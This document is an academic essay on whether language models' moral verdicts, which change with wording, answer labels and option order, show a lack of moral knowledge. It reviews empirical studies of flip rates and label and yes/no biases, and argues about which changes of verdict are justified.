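Their proposal does not excuse reversals, because they also expect a reasonable agent to be consistent across morally similar situations. They value justifications only if the agent would treat the same considerations as binding in similar cases. None of the 69 papers tested whether models' stated reasons were the real grounds for their verdicts. Until someone tests this, consistent reasons may be no better evidence of an underlying judgment than consistent verdicts.

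In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Lazar and others broke moral judgment into steps and compared six models with people on each. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Each model and person had to list the morally relevant features of a case, give them weights that added up to 100, explain why they mattered, reach an overall judgment and say what further information would help. For each case, the researchers picked the best of several human responses, which made the comparison harder for the models. Online assessors then chose between two responses at a time on each step.

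The first experiment used 12 cases from published research and 590 assessors. No model did significantly worse than the human responses on any step, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five. Its advantage in finding the relevant features was 0.33 on the study's log-odds scale, which means GPT-4o would win about 58% of direct comparisons with the human responses.

For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. They also added responses from professional philosophers. The 586 assessors judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 significantly worse than the non-philosophers at identifying the relevant features. Claude's score of −0.35 corresponds to winning about 41% of comparisons. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or drawing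 a conclusion, and the philosophers did no better than the non-philosophers.

These results give the defence only partial support. The models connected features with reasons about as well as people did, and a test that recorded only verdicts would have missed this ability. But three models did worse at noticing which facts mattered, and a better answer format would not fix that. The study also collected only one response per model for each case, so it doesn't show whether a model's reasons stay the same when its verdict changes. In discussing earlier research, the study treats reversals under simple rewording as a sign that models rely on linguistic patterns instead of moral understanding.

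### Choosing the format after seeing the answers

If defenders of this view blame the format for every wrong answer and credit the model for every right one, no evidence could refute their claim that the model is competent. They need to specify in advance which ways of asking reveal what a model knows.

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the way of asking matters. The researchers gave models passages about ethics from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and asked them to recover an argument's premises from its conclusion, or the reverse. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1, deducting points for both missing claims and unnecessary ones. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. They lost many of the points by listing too many claims or splitting one claim into two. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5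 how many premises to find, its score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66.

In a follow-up with five models, scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.68 when the researchers picked the best format for each model after seeing the results. Kierans and colleagues warn that this selection also picks up lucky runs. When they applied one improved format to all five models, the average rose only from 0.51 to 0.58. The old format had hidden some ability, but choosing formats afterwards made the hidden part look about twice as large. The grader also agreed only moderately with a human, so some of the remaining gap may come from the grading.

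No format is best for everything, so it is hard to choose one in advance. Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences helped models in Hu and Frank's grammar test, but when Zheng and colleagues removed the letters labelling the options and compared the options in a similar way, accuracy usually fell. Defenders of this view could choose a format using clear cases, where they can check the answers, and then use it for new cases.

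Defenders of this view also need to treat people and models alike. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether we may ignore people's slips when we assess their competence but count every slip by a model against it. If we discount a philosopher's framing effects as lapses in performance, we should be ready to discount comparable lapses in a model. If we count both as evidence against competence, comparing models with people doesn't support the defence.

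### Whether reporting belongs to the process

A reliabilist may object that the step from judgment to label is part of the process that has to be reliable. A thermometer with an accurate sensor but a faulty display is unreliable. Similarly, if a model's computation favours the right verdict but then often produces the wrong letter, the whole process often ends in error.

The reply is that knowledge depends on how a belief arises, and a belief can arise before anyone reports it. Kate acquired hers by studying, before she panicked. This reply works for a model only if the model also has a judgment that exists apart from its answer. The label formula combines the preference for a letter and the preference for an option in a single calculation, and it doesn't show that the preference for an option comes first or has any other effect. If the model also used its preference for an option when it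 gave advice or explained the case in its own words, we would have more reason to treat that preference as a judgment and the letter as a faulty report of it.

Users, however, see only the answers a model gives. A doctor may know the right dose but write it so badly that the pharmacist reads another. She still has the knowledge, but the pharmacist can't safely rely on her prescription. Similarly, evidence of hidden competence could support the claim that a model knows an answer without making its stated verdict trustworthy. But people who ask a chatbot for advice seldom make it choose between A and B. Label bias may therefore make a model look worse in experiments than it is in ordinary use, where the wording of the question is more likely to cause problems.

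### Telling a masked judgment from an absent one

If a judgment is masked, removing the obstacle should reveal the same verdict each time. Researchers could remove the letters, let the model explain itself freely, and ask what the employee should do next. A masked judgment that the employee acted wrongly should show up in all three, as the babies' expectations did once the test no longer depended on their hands. If the verdicts vary as much as before, the model is more like Nim, whose difficulty with language remained when he no longer had to speak.

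The verdicts revealed by removing the biases must also be correct where we can check them, since consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Removing the biases may reveal more than one verdict. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) controlled for order, wording and labels in forced choices, some about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. It found that several underlying rankings predicted models' preferences better than a single ranking did. A model with several rankings may have no single verdict for the format to hide.

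Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct evidence comes from inside the model. Researchers trained small networks to do clock arithmetic and found that a general method for finding the answer was present while memorized answers still interfered with it. Performance improved once training had removed the memorized answers. A comparable finding about morality would identify an internal state that tracks whether acts are wrong, and a separate process that favours the answer "A". Suppressing that process should make the verdicts steady without changing which acts the model condemns. Finding the internal state alone would not be enough, because the verdicts might not depend on it.

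## The view that some changes of verdict are justified

A model can also change its verdict because two questions call for different answers. If a user says that an employee read a colleague's private messages, the model may reasonably call this wrong. If another user adds that the colleague had asked the employee to look for an address in the messages, the model should call it permissible. On this view, a change of verdict is evidence of error only if nothing morally relevant changed and only one of the answers was acceptable.

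These conditions weaken the f/2 bound, which holds only if every flip involves two answers that cannot both be right. Suppose a model reverses 25 of 100 verdicts. In 10 of those cases the new wording added a relevant fact, and in 5 the model was choosing between permissible options. Only in the remaining 10 must one of the two verdicts be false, so the minimum average error rate falls from 12.5% to 5%. The model may have made errors in the other 15 cases too, but the flips alone don't show that.

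### Consistency as a norm with exceptions

*Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, a position paper by Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, challenges the common assumption that language models should be morally consistent. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that, for each, inconsistency is sometimes both justified and desirable. They still regard consistency as a norm, but one that a good enough reason can override. They think a model may depart from it when recognizable moral or contextual reasons justify the departure and the model makes those reasons transparent.

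Someone might want such exceptions to cover cases where a model corrects a mistake. For example, a user might ask about the employee, and the model might say that he acted wrongly until the user points out a fact that it had overlooked. If the model then says that he acted permissibly, it contradicts its first verdict, and one of the two verdicts was false. The change is still justified, because an adviser who could never correct a mistake would be less reliable. This justification doesn't apply to most experiments on models, because the model sees each version of a case in a separate conversation.

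Separate conversations also make transparency harder. A model can't explain why it is departing from a verdict it has no record of. It can only give its reasons with each answer, for instance that the employee acted wrongly unless the colleague had agreed. If it tells every user this, its underlying view never changes. So when a relevant fact explains a change of verdict, allowing the inconsistency is much the same as requiring consistent reasons.

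Stenseke and colleagues also argue that recent benchmarks, or standard tests, are misguided and potentially counterproductive because they treat moral consistency as an unqualified good. A developer who trained a model to score well on such a test might teach it to ignore facts that matter, such as whether a prisoner was rightly convicted. The complaint is weaker against tests that change only the wording, such as *SaGE* (2024), which compares models' answers to moral questions that mean the same thing. If the meaning really is the same, the model has no reason to change its answer. *SaGE* also found that accuracy and consistency are not directly related, so a developer can't assume that a more consistent model is right more often.

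Stenseke and colleagues instead prefer methods that assess how a model reasons and allow for several moral outlooks. *MoReBench* (Chiu 2026) is a test with both features, and it includes 150 examples of reasoning under five major ethical theories. Models favoured some theories, such as Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty. If a user asks a model what a utilitarian would say and then what a Kantian would say, opposite answers do not contradict each other, because each describes what a different theory implies.

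### What a narrator or a word can convey

In a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a traveller called Jim can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them himself. Experimenters told some participants that the traveller was "Jim" and others that it was "you". According to figures Demaree-Cotton collected, 53% of non-philosophers thought Jim was morally obliged to shoot, but only 19% thought so when the traveller was "you".

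Sinnott-Armstrong regards the identity of the agent as morally irrelevant, so he counts the difference between the two groups' verdicts as a framing effect. Demaree-Cotton doubts this, because participants know a great deal about their own attitudes, emotions and abilities and almost nothing about Jim's. They may reasonably infer that the two agents would differ in their motives, in the psychological consequences they would suffer, or in their ability to carry out the act. If so, the two groups judged different cases and their verdicts don't conflict. Her defence of human intuitions hardly depends on this point, because leaving out all four comparisons of this type would raise the average share of stable verdicts only from 79.8% to 81%.

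Her explanation has trouble accounting for the philosophers' answers in the same experiment. Among them, 36% thought that "you" were obliged to shoot and 9% thought that Jim was, the reverse of the pattern among non-philosophers. If "you" conveyed some fact that weakened the obligation, it should have lowered both groups' figures. Perhaps philosophers assume different things about themselves, but a defender of her explanation would have to say what those things are and why they matter.

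"You" is even less clear when the reader is a language model. A model might take the word to mean an AI system and answer that such a system should never kill on its own initiative. It could then give a different verdict on Jim without contradicting itself. A change of narrator can also bring in new details. The employee is likely to mention why he suspected theft, and his colleague how personal the messages were. Such details may explain some of the shifts that experimenters find when they change the point of view.

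A single word can also add information about the case. A user who writes that the employee "snooped" suggests that he had no good reason to look, so a model that changes its verdict because of that word is responding to information about the case. That information may be unreliable, which gives the model a reason to ask a question or state its assumption, but the two verdicts still don't contradict each other.

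### Choosing and judging

Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it equally. A model that recommends treating the first patient when asked today and the second when asked tomorrow does not contradict itself, because neither answer includes the claim that the other choice would be wrong. But if its answer today is that treating the first patient would be wrong, and its answer tomorrow is that it would not be, one of those answers is false.

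Demaree-Cotton, who left experiments on choice out of her count, thinks people probably process the two questions differently. The experiment with the largest effect in her survey asked "Should Karl perform the proposed action?" Its opening instructions told participants to answer in terms of morality, but the question didn't repeat this, and she suspects that practical considerations influenced the answers. Models may also handle the two tasks differently. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* cites an observation from the MoralBench benchmark that models that do well at agreeing or disagreeing with moral statements often struggle to choose between two of them.

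The distinction is harder to apply when a model is asked which option is better. Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements* describes an experiment in which models had to pick the better of two options for a self-driving car, such as hitting pedestrians or swerving into a barrier and killing the passengers. Labelling the options with letters instead of numbers could change the answer. If "better" means morally better, the two answers conflict, because an option can't be both better and worse than the other. If the options are equally good and the model can't answer that they are, its choice is more like a random pick.

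A tester can separate these possibilities by asking, in new conversations, whether each option is permissible. If the model answers yes for both, its changed choice is harmless. If it answers that swerving would be wrong and then chooses to swerve, its choice contradicts its own judgment.

### Verdicts that depend on local custom

Local custom determines what counts as rude and, in part, what people owe one another. Leaving no tip cheats a waiter where everyone expects tips to make up most of his pay, but not where his employer pays him in full. A model that condemns leaving no tip in the first place but not in the second is right both times, because the same principle, that people should get what they are owed, applies in both.

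Differences in local custom can justify a change of verdict only when the verdict depends on custom, as it may with tipping. Robbing a waiter is wrong whatever the local custom on tipping. The prompt must also indicate where the act took place. The language of a question may suggest the place, which could explain some differences in verdict between languages, but someone who writes in Hindi may live in London. If the model is responding to location, naming the same city in both prompts should remove the difference.

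### Whether moral truths form a system

A more ambitious defence denies that moral truths have to fit together. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that truths form a web into which lies don't fit. If Amodei is right, a model could use the connections between truths to fill gaps and correct errors in its training text. Queloz borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, a three-by-three grid containing a single x. Someone who knows that the x is in the second row, but not in its last square, can work out that it isn't in the third column. Similarly, a detective exposes lying witnesses because their story eventually conflicts with something she has established.

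Value pluralists, such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, hold that there are several distinct values, that people often cannot realize all of them together, and that no common unit or general ranking settles the conflicts. Queloz describes two forms of conflict. In the first, I ought to tell a lie in light of kindness and ought not to in light of honesty. In the second, I ought to do each of two things but can't do both. When two beliefs about geography conflict, we infer that at least one of them is false. Queloz argues that when moral beliefs conflict in these ways, we may instead have discovered a real dilemma, and we need not lose confidence in either belief. Even after we decide, the value we sacrificed still has a claim on us, so we may feel regret or owe someone an apology.

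For a utilitarian, the only basic obligation is to maximize utility, so a conflict between duties disappears once we know which act does that. A Kantian can say that if two duties can't both be fulfilled, one of them was only an apparent duty.

Even if the pluralists are right, their argument justifies fewer reversals than it seems to. "In light of kindness he ought to lie" and "in light of honesty he ought not to lie" are compatible because each is about a different value. But "the lie was wrong, all things considered" and "the lie was not wrong, all things considered" contradict each other, and neither of Queloz's two forms of conflict makes both true. So pluralism makes conflict between moral principles a poor sign of error, but opposite overall verdicts on the same act are as strong a sign of error as they were before.

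An example from *Incoherent by Design?* shows how much this matters for counting contradictions. One response called an equitable distribution between branches obligatory. Another said that the benefits of giving priority to the busiest branches might justify less equal access. The study obtained both responses under a utilitarian stance, which recognizes only one basic value, so they are hard to reconcile as a pluralist would, by treating the first as a claim about fairness and the second as a claim about benefit. It is easier to defend the change by pointing out that the prompts differed. The paper attributes such changes to models adjusting to "shifting utility signals", and if those signals described different benefits, a utilitarian should have changed her answer too.

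Queloz's argument also creates a problem for anyone who uses it to defend models. If moral truths don't support one another, a model can infer less about unfamiliar cases from the familiar ones it gets right. Queloz therefore expects models to have significantly more difficulty with morality than with subjects such as geography. Making a model's principles consistent could even take it further from the truth. He criticizes researchers who extracted moral requirements from a model's training data and filtered out the inconsistent ones, because the filter may have removed real moral conflicts.

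Some decisions also depend on who is making them. Queloz discusses Ruth Chang's view that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. Someone deciding between careers in philosophy and consulting may know every relevant consideration and still have to work out which matters most to her. Two people in her position could rightly decide differently, so a model could give them different advice if they had told it about different priorities. A model that recommends whichever career is labelled option A doesn't contradict anything, but its choice is as arbitrary as a coin toss, and the person's own priorities should settle the question. Chang denies that a coin toss is good enough for options on a par.

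### Sorting innocent changes from guilty ones

Any two prompts differ in some way, and a fluent model can usually produce a reason for either verdict. Without a test, a defender could excuse every reversal. A tester should first set aside test-retest disagreement, which can't be a response to new information. Queloz quotes Williams's remark that beliefs which change too often for internal reasons are "something like propositional moods". The tester should also check that the model was judging an act and not choosing between acts it considers permissible. The remaining flips can go through this procedure:

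1. Name a difference between the two presentations that bears on the verdict, and say which way it should push the verdict, before reading the model's explanation.
2. Ask the model to explain its verdict, and check whether it cites that difference.
3. Check whether the model responds to the same difference in other cases, and in the same direction.

Suppose a model sides with the employee when he tells the story and with his colleague when the colleague tells it. A defender of the model suggests that only the employee's version implied he had evidence of theft. To check, the tester can state this evidence in both versions. If the verdicts now agree, the model was probably responding to the evidence. If the model still sides with whoever is speaking, the defender needs another explanation.

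The tester shouldn't help the model by asking whether the evidence matters. MINT Research warns that standard benchmarks may leave models with much less moral reasoning to do, because they point out the relevant features in advance. Even an unprompted explanation is limited evidence, because the model may have produced the reason only after reaching the verdict, so its behaviour in other cases matters too.

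Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, provide some evidence about this. They used 302 dilemmas in which an agent can follow or break a moral rule, such as "Do not kill", and changed them in up to three ways. They spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the agent. Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, across three question formats and both orders of the options. For each change, the researchers measured

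shift = P(break the rule, changed version) − P(break the rule, original version),

where each probability is an average over the formats and orders, which reduces the influence of any bias towards one position. Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

The researchers also calculated the average difference that each type of change made to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. Adding this difference to the activations in 32 other dilemmas strengthened the shift, and subtracting it weakened or reversed the shift. So the model's response to family ties, for example, has something in common across different stories, as one would expect if it were responding to the ties themselves.

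It is less clear whether the shifts were justified. The researchers tried to keep the core outcomes the same, so spelling out the benefits may have added little that the models couldn't already infer. Yet this change had the largest average effect on the models. In a survey of 132 people, it had the smallest effect, 8.3 points, compared with 12.2 when the victim was someone close. Replacing a stranger with one's own child adds a fact that many people consider morally relevant, but a reminder of the benefits may not. Sauter and Schirmer also acknowledge that they had no control for morally irrelevant changes. If an irrelevant sentence had shifted the models' choices just as much, the shifts would be poor evidence that the models respond to moral reasons. And because the models were choosing actions, even a complete reversal would not have shown that they held contradictory moral beliefs.

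The procedure doesn't justify a change from "wrong" to "permissible" when only the labels or the order of the options has changed. "A: wrong, B: permissible" and "A: permissible, B: wrong" offer the same two verdicts on the same act, so there is no relevant difference between them. Swapping the labels doesn't change the local customs or make privacy less important. At most, the order might hint at the answer the questioner expects, but her expectation doesn't make the employee's act right or wrong, and an order set at random doesn't convey even that hint.

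The colleague had not consented in either version, so his lack of consent can't explain the change, even if the model gives it as a reason. Responding to labels in the same way across many cases doesn't justify the change either, because a model biased towards the letter A would be just as consistent, even on chemistry questions.

A model that would call the same act either wrong or permissible depending on the labels does not know which verdict is true. A defender might reply that some cases are so close that reasonable people could give either verdict. That may show that the model didn't reason badly, but it doesn't support the claim that the model knows the answer. If the act was wrong, the verdict "permissible" was false, even if it seemed reasonable.

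## How far verdicts change with wording, labels and order

A verdict should not change when only the labels or the order of the options changes, because the case is still the same. Open models from 2023 and 2024 often changed their verdicts when this happened. The models that researchers tested in 2026 rarely changed their verdicts after a paraphrase, but the order of the options and the required answer word still affected many of them.

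### The driverless-car experiments

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018, Awad and colleagues asked people what a driverless car with failed brakes should do when someone will die either way. In 2024 Takemoto put dilemmas of the same type to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Each prompt described two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and required a one-word answer on which was better for autonomous driving. For features such as age and species, he calculated how much more often each model spared one group than the other. He concluded that the models shared several human preferences, such as saving people over pets.

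Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 scenarios with Llama 2 7B. The number is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. About 80% of the replies picked a case, and the results almost exactly matched Takemoto's. The researchers then made three small changes to the prompt. If the original prompt was "Case 1: X, Case 2: Y", the new versions were:

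- reversed labels: "Case 2: X, Case 1: Y";
- reversed content: "Case 1: Y, Case 2: X";
- letters: "(A): X, (B): Y".

Changing the labels does not change who lives or dies. When the options were labeled with letters, the model almost always picked (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed. When the labels were reversed, it strongly preferred Case 1 regardless of the content.

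The result with letters was puzzling because a model that always picks the second option should show no preferences. Oh and Demberg traced the apparent preferences to a flaw in Takemoto's scenarios. About 75% of the time, Case 1 saved the larger group when the groups differed in size, and the pets when the choice was between people and pets. A program that always printed "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to favour saving more lives and to favour pets over people.

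The researchers rebuilt the scenarios so that each feature appeared about equally often in both positions, then tested eight models. Two versions of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, picked Case 2 in 99% and 96% of scenarios and showed few preferences. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B had clearer preferences, but many differed from those Takemoto had reported.

### Flip rates in four open models

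Oh and Demberg then counted flips case by case in four open models. They used eight prompts with "Case" labels and the same eight with letters as labels. Besides the reversals, they changed the punctuation between sections, turned the last instruction into a question, asked which case was better "for you", and told the model never to start its reply with "I". They measured flip rates by comparing each new prompt's verdicts with the original's.

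| Model and year of release | Average flip rate, "Case" labels | Average flip rate, letters | Same answer to all 16 prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 47.8% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 19.7% | 41.3% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 34.1% | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 16.4% | 25.4% | 12.6% |

Answering by coin toss would give a flip rate of 50%. Llama 2's rate was 97% with letter labels and the ban on "I", because it mostly picked Case 1 in the original format and always picked (B) in the new one.

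Mistral 7B flipped 10% of its answers when the labels changed places and 78% when the contents did. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for one label, but a preference for one position fits the figures better. A model that always picked the first outcome listed would never flip when only the labels changed places and would always flip when only the contents did. A model that always picked the outcome labelled "Case 1" would flip after either change.

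The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so some answers would have flipped even if the original prompt had simply been repeated. They did not report that rate. In Llama 3.1 70B with "Case" labels, two punctuation changes, the question ending, and the ban on "I" each flipped between 10.9% and 11.7% of answers. Most of these flips may have come from sampling, which would explain why the rates are so similar. But listing (B) before (A) flipped 52% of answers, too many for that amount of sampling variation to explain.

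A model gives the same answer to all 16 prompts only if none of the other 15 answers differs from its original one. If flips in Llama 3.1 70B had been independent, about 2% of cases would have kept the same answer throughout, but 12.6% did. The same cases therefore tended to flip repeatedly, which is relevant to Demaree-Cotton's question about how several framing effects combine. Some of this clustering arises simply because all 15 comparisons use the same original answer.

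How often answers flipped also depended on how the two groups differed. For each of six features, Oh and Demberg selected about 1,000 cases in which the groups differed only in that feature. They compared three prompts at a time and counted a flip unless all three answers matched, so coin tosses would flip 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B's average flip rate was 16% when it chose between people and pets, 22% between more and fewer lives, and 70% between men and women.

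The last figure is close to chance, but that is hard to call a moral failing. Someone's sex is no reason to let them die, so a person forced to choose might well toss a coin. Oh and Demberg think that models should ideally decline to make such difficult choices. Llama 2 13B usually declined, and they left it out of the results because it gave too few valid answers.

### When the right answer is obvious

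The four models might have changed their answers because they couldn't follow the instructions. To check, Oh and Demberg gave them choices with an obvious answer, in which the car either drives into the pedestrians or swerves and spares them. With "Case" labels, average accuracy ranged from 88% for Mistral 7B to 99% for Llama 3.1 70B. With letters as labels, Llama 2 7B fell to 51%, about the same as guessing, but Llama 3.1 70B still scored 94%. The researchers conclude that larger models understand the task and fail on dilemmas because they can't reason properly about conflicting values.

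The models' clear verdicts were less secure than these averages suggest. Llama 3.1 70B was right under all 16 prompts in only 64.5% of cases. More than half of the failures involved the prompt that listed (B) before (A), where its accuracy was 79%. People rarely write options in that order, so these failures are weak evidence that the model's ordinary verdicts were unsafe. Asking which option is better "for you" is much more natural, and it reduced accuracy to 90% when the options were labelled with letters.

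### Paraphrases

Larger models already answered fairly consistently across paraphrases in 2024. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested GPT-4o and several open models with at least 34 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, using several wordings of each question on topics ranging from Thanksgiving to euthanasia. They also read the English paraphrases and found that only three out of 657 on controversial topics had changed the meaning.

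Moore and colleagues found that the large models they tested were about as consistent across paraphrases as 81 human participants, or more so, and were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. Their scores measure how far the probabilities of the answers moved between wordings, not how often the answers changed. Most of their questions asked whether to support or oppose something, and few asked for a verdict on a particular act.

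Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave moral scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model answered in an instant mode and in a thinking mode, where it generates more reasoning before answering. In both modes, every model gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases.

Thinking did not make the models more consistent across paraphrases. Claude and DeepSeek each gave matching verdicts on all ten pairs in instant mode and on nine in thinking mode. Average thinking per answer ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen, so the experiment barely tested how longer reasoning would affect Claude.

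Ten pairs are too few to measure a flip rate precisely. A model that flipped on a quarter of all such pairs would still give matching verdicts on at least nine out of ten about 24% of the time. Because the sample is so small, Madur gives intervals of roughly 20 percentage points either way. Across the five models and two modes, the verdicts matched in 94 of 100 comparisons, a flip rate of 6%, but the 100 comparisons are not independent because every model judged the same ten pairs. The 6% rate is close to the 7.5% that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for surface edits. Some of the flips may be chance, since in some settings the verdict varied between identical runs on as many as 7 of the 100 scenarios.

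Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, used more cases and measured test-retest disagreement directly. They prepared 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. In one, the parents of a very premature baby want treatment to continue, while several clinicians worry that it is doing too much harm. When 25 physicians judged the dilemmas, neither option got more than 70% support in 24 of the 50.

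The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as follows:

1. They had GPT-5.2 separate the neutral text of each case from the phrases that carried ethical weight, such as a statement of what the patient wanted.
2. They reworded one of these phrases at a time, at five strengths that ranged from changing about 20% of the words to changing all of them.
3. They ran every version ten times and counted the answers that differed from the model's majority answer to the original.

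Rerunning the original text gave a flip rate of 3%. Paraphrases averaged below 9% at every strength, and the difference from the reruns was not statistically significant. Paraphrasing may still have had an effect, because the test compares ranks and can miss a difference if a few cases account for most of the extra flips. Heavier rewording also caused slightly more flips, although its strength explained less than 0.3% of the variation.

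A low flip rate alone could mean that the models were ignoring the reworded phrases. Chandak and colleagues therefore ran a control that reversed the phrases' meaning, for example by switching which treatment a patient preferred. The flip rate rose to 23%, so the models were using what the phrases meant. Haas and colleagues recommended combining relevant and irrelevant changes in this way.

Even so, 77% of answers stayed the same after the reversal. Some of them probably should have, since other considerations could still have favoured the same option. We can't tell whether the 23% that changed were too few without knowing which reversals should have changed the verdict.

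Chandak and colleagues reran the original cases in July 2026 with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the same answer in at least nine of ten runs on 92% of cases, compared with 80% for GPT-5.2. The newer model was therefore more consistent when the same case was repeated, but the rerun did not test whether paraphrasing changes its answers.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) checked more carefully that its paraphrases kept the facts the same. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 questions about which of two situations to deal with first, and two other models rejected any rewording that changed the facts or the options. The study concludes that its results were robust to the remaining 262 rewordings, but warns that others might have an effect.

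### Order and answer words in newer models

Changing the order of the answer options is a harder test for many models, and these paraphrase tests did not measure its effect. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reversed the options in highly ambiguous moral scenarios and found that the starting model changed 14.3% of its verdicts. Adding four arbitrary worked examples to the prompt reduced this to 4.3%, which suggests that difficulty with the format caused some of the changes.

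When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the wrongs in each pair, the ranking or its pattern of violations changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. The share of individual choices that flipped could be much lower, because each comparison involves 21 choices and a single flip can change the result. If flips were independent, a flip rate of about 9% per choice would leave only about four of the 30 comparisons unchanged (0.91²¹ ≈ 0.14). Grok's drastic reversals suggest that the flips came in clusters, so the average rate may well have been higher than 9%. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, with three of its six comparisons unchanged.

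Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested the most recent models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. The experiment used 20 dilemmas and ten models in 23 configurations, with about 1.35 million trials. It asked models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. It also varied whether "yes" or "no" came first. The overall bias is

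b = p₊ − p₋,

where p₊ is the probability that the model endorses the action when endorsing it takes a "yes", and p₋ is the probability when endorsing it takes a "no". A model that treats the two questions as opposites scores 0.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had the largest bias, −0.91. A bias toward the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and a bias toward the option printed last for −0.21, though Huang says these estimates are based on incomplete data. With thinking on, the overall bias was 0.70 smaller.

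GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked nearly unbiased on this test, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42, whether that meant approving of the action or opposing it. Yes/no questions alone would not have revealed this bias. Every configuration had at least one detectable bias, although all of Opus 5's were small at maximum reasoning.

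Models' verdicts were more stable in free answers. When Huang let models answer in their own words, two other models judged that 97.5% of the replies committed to one side. For a typical model, these decisions correlated at 0.87 with ratings of the same actions on a numerical scale. This supports the view that yes/no answers can hide a more stable preference, though the preference need not be correct.

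### Why some rates are high and others low

Flip rates depend partly on how many of the test cases are close calls for the model. Huang describes this with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m) / s)),

where p is the probability of endorsing an action, θ is how strongly the model favours it on a scale from −1 to 1, m is the pull of the answer format, and s is how gradually the model moves from rejecting to endorsing as θ rises. As with a preference for the letter A, a pull that reverses a weak preference barely affects a strong one.

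A low flip rate can therefore mean that a model resists irrelevant changes, or only that few of the dilemmas were close calls for it. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to a tie on 17 of 18 dilemmas, and the answer word still had almost no effect, which is good evidence of stability. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small overall bias, but it was close to a tie on only three dilemmas, and Huang attributes the small bias to two large effects in opposite directions.

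This helps explain why models change their verdicts more on dilemmas than on clear cases, but a dilemma for people may not be a close call for a model. Chandak and colleagues found almost no relation between how much physicians disagreed about a case and how much a model's answers varied between runs. The model may weigh the considerations in a settled way, or it may be overconfident.

Newer and larger models are probably more stable too. In Oh and Demberg's tests, the largest model had the lowest average flip rates. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, which is not specific to moral questions, found a strong bias towards certain positions in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and almost none in thinking models such as DeepSeek-V3.2. But Huang found that neither a model's size nor its release date predicted its pattern of biases.

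The experiments also differ in what they changed and how the models could answer. Oh and Demberg required one-word answers and reversed labels and contents, while Chandak and colleagues only reworded the description. None of these studies tested old and new models on the same cases in the same format, so we can't tell how much of the fall in flip rates is due to better models.

### What the rates imply about error

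If two opposite verdicts on a case can't both be right, the average error rate is at least half the flip rate.

| Test | Flip rate | Minimum average error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Oh and Demberg: Llama 2 7B, "Case" labels | 47.8% | 23.9% |
| Oh and Demberg: Llama 3.1 70B, "Case" labels | 16.4% | 8.2% |
| Oh and Demberg: Llama 3.1 70B, (B) listed before (A) | 52.4% | 26.2% |
| *Consistency Is Not Validity*: options reversed | 14.3% | 7.2% |
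| Chandak and colleagues: paraphrases, three models | under 9% | under 4.5% |
| Madur: ten paraphrase pairs, five models | 6% | 3% |

The condition may not hold in every row. Both recommendations in the clinical cases are medically reasonable, so a model that switches between them may not be making an error. The same goes for a model that switches when choosing whether a driverless car should hit a man or a woman. Madur's figure is easier to interpret because the models had to give a moral judgment, but it rests on the fewest cases.

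Under its two worst prompts, Llama 2 7B exceeded the 90% flip rate a critic would need to establish Sinnott-Armstrong's error rate of 45%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias of −0.91 would also imply a flip rate of at least 91%, if a model must either approve of or oppose an action. But someone torn over a dilemma may neither approve nor oppose the action, and may honestly answer "no" to both questions.

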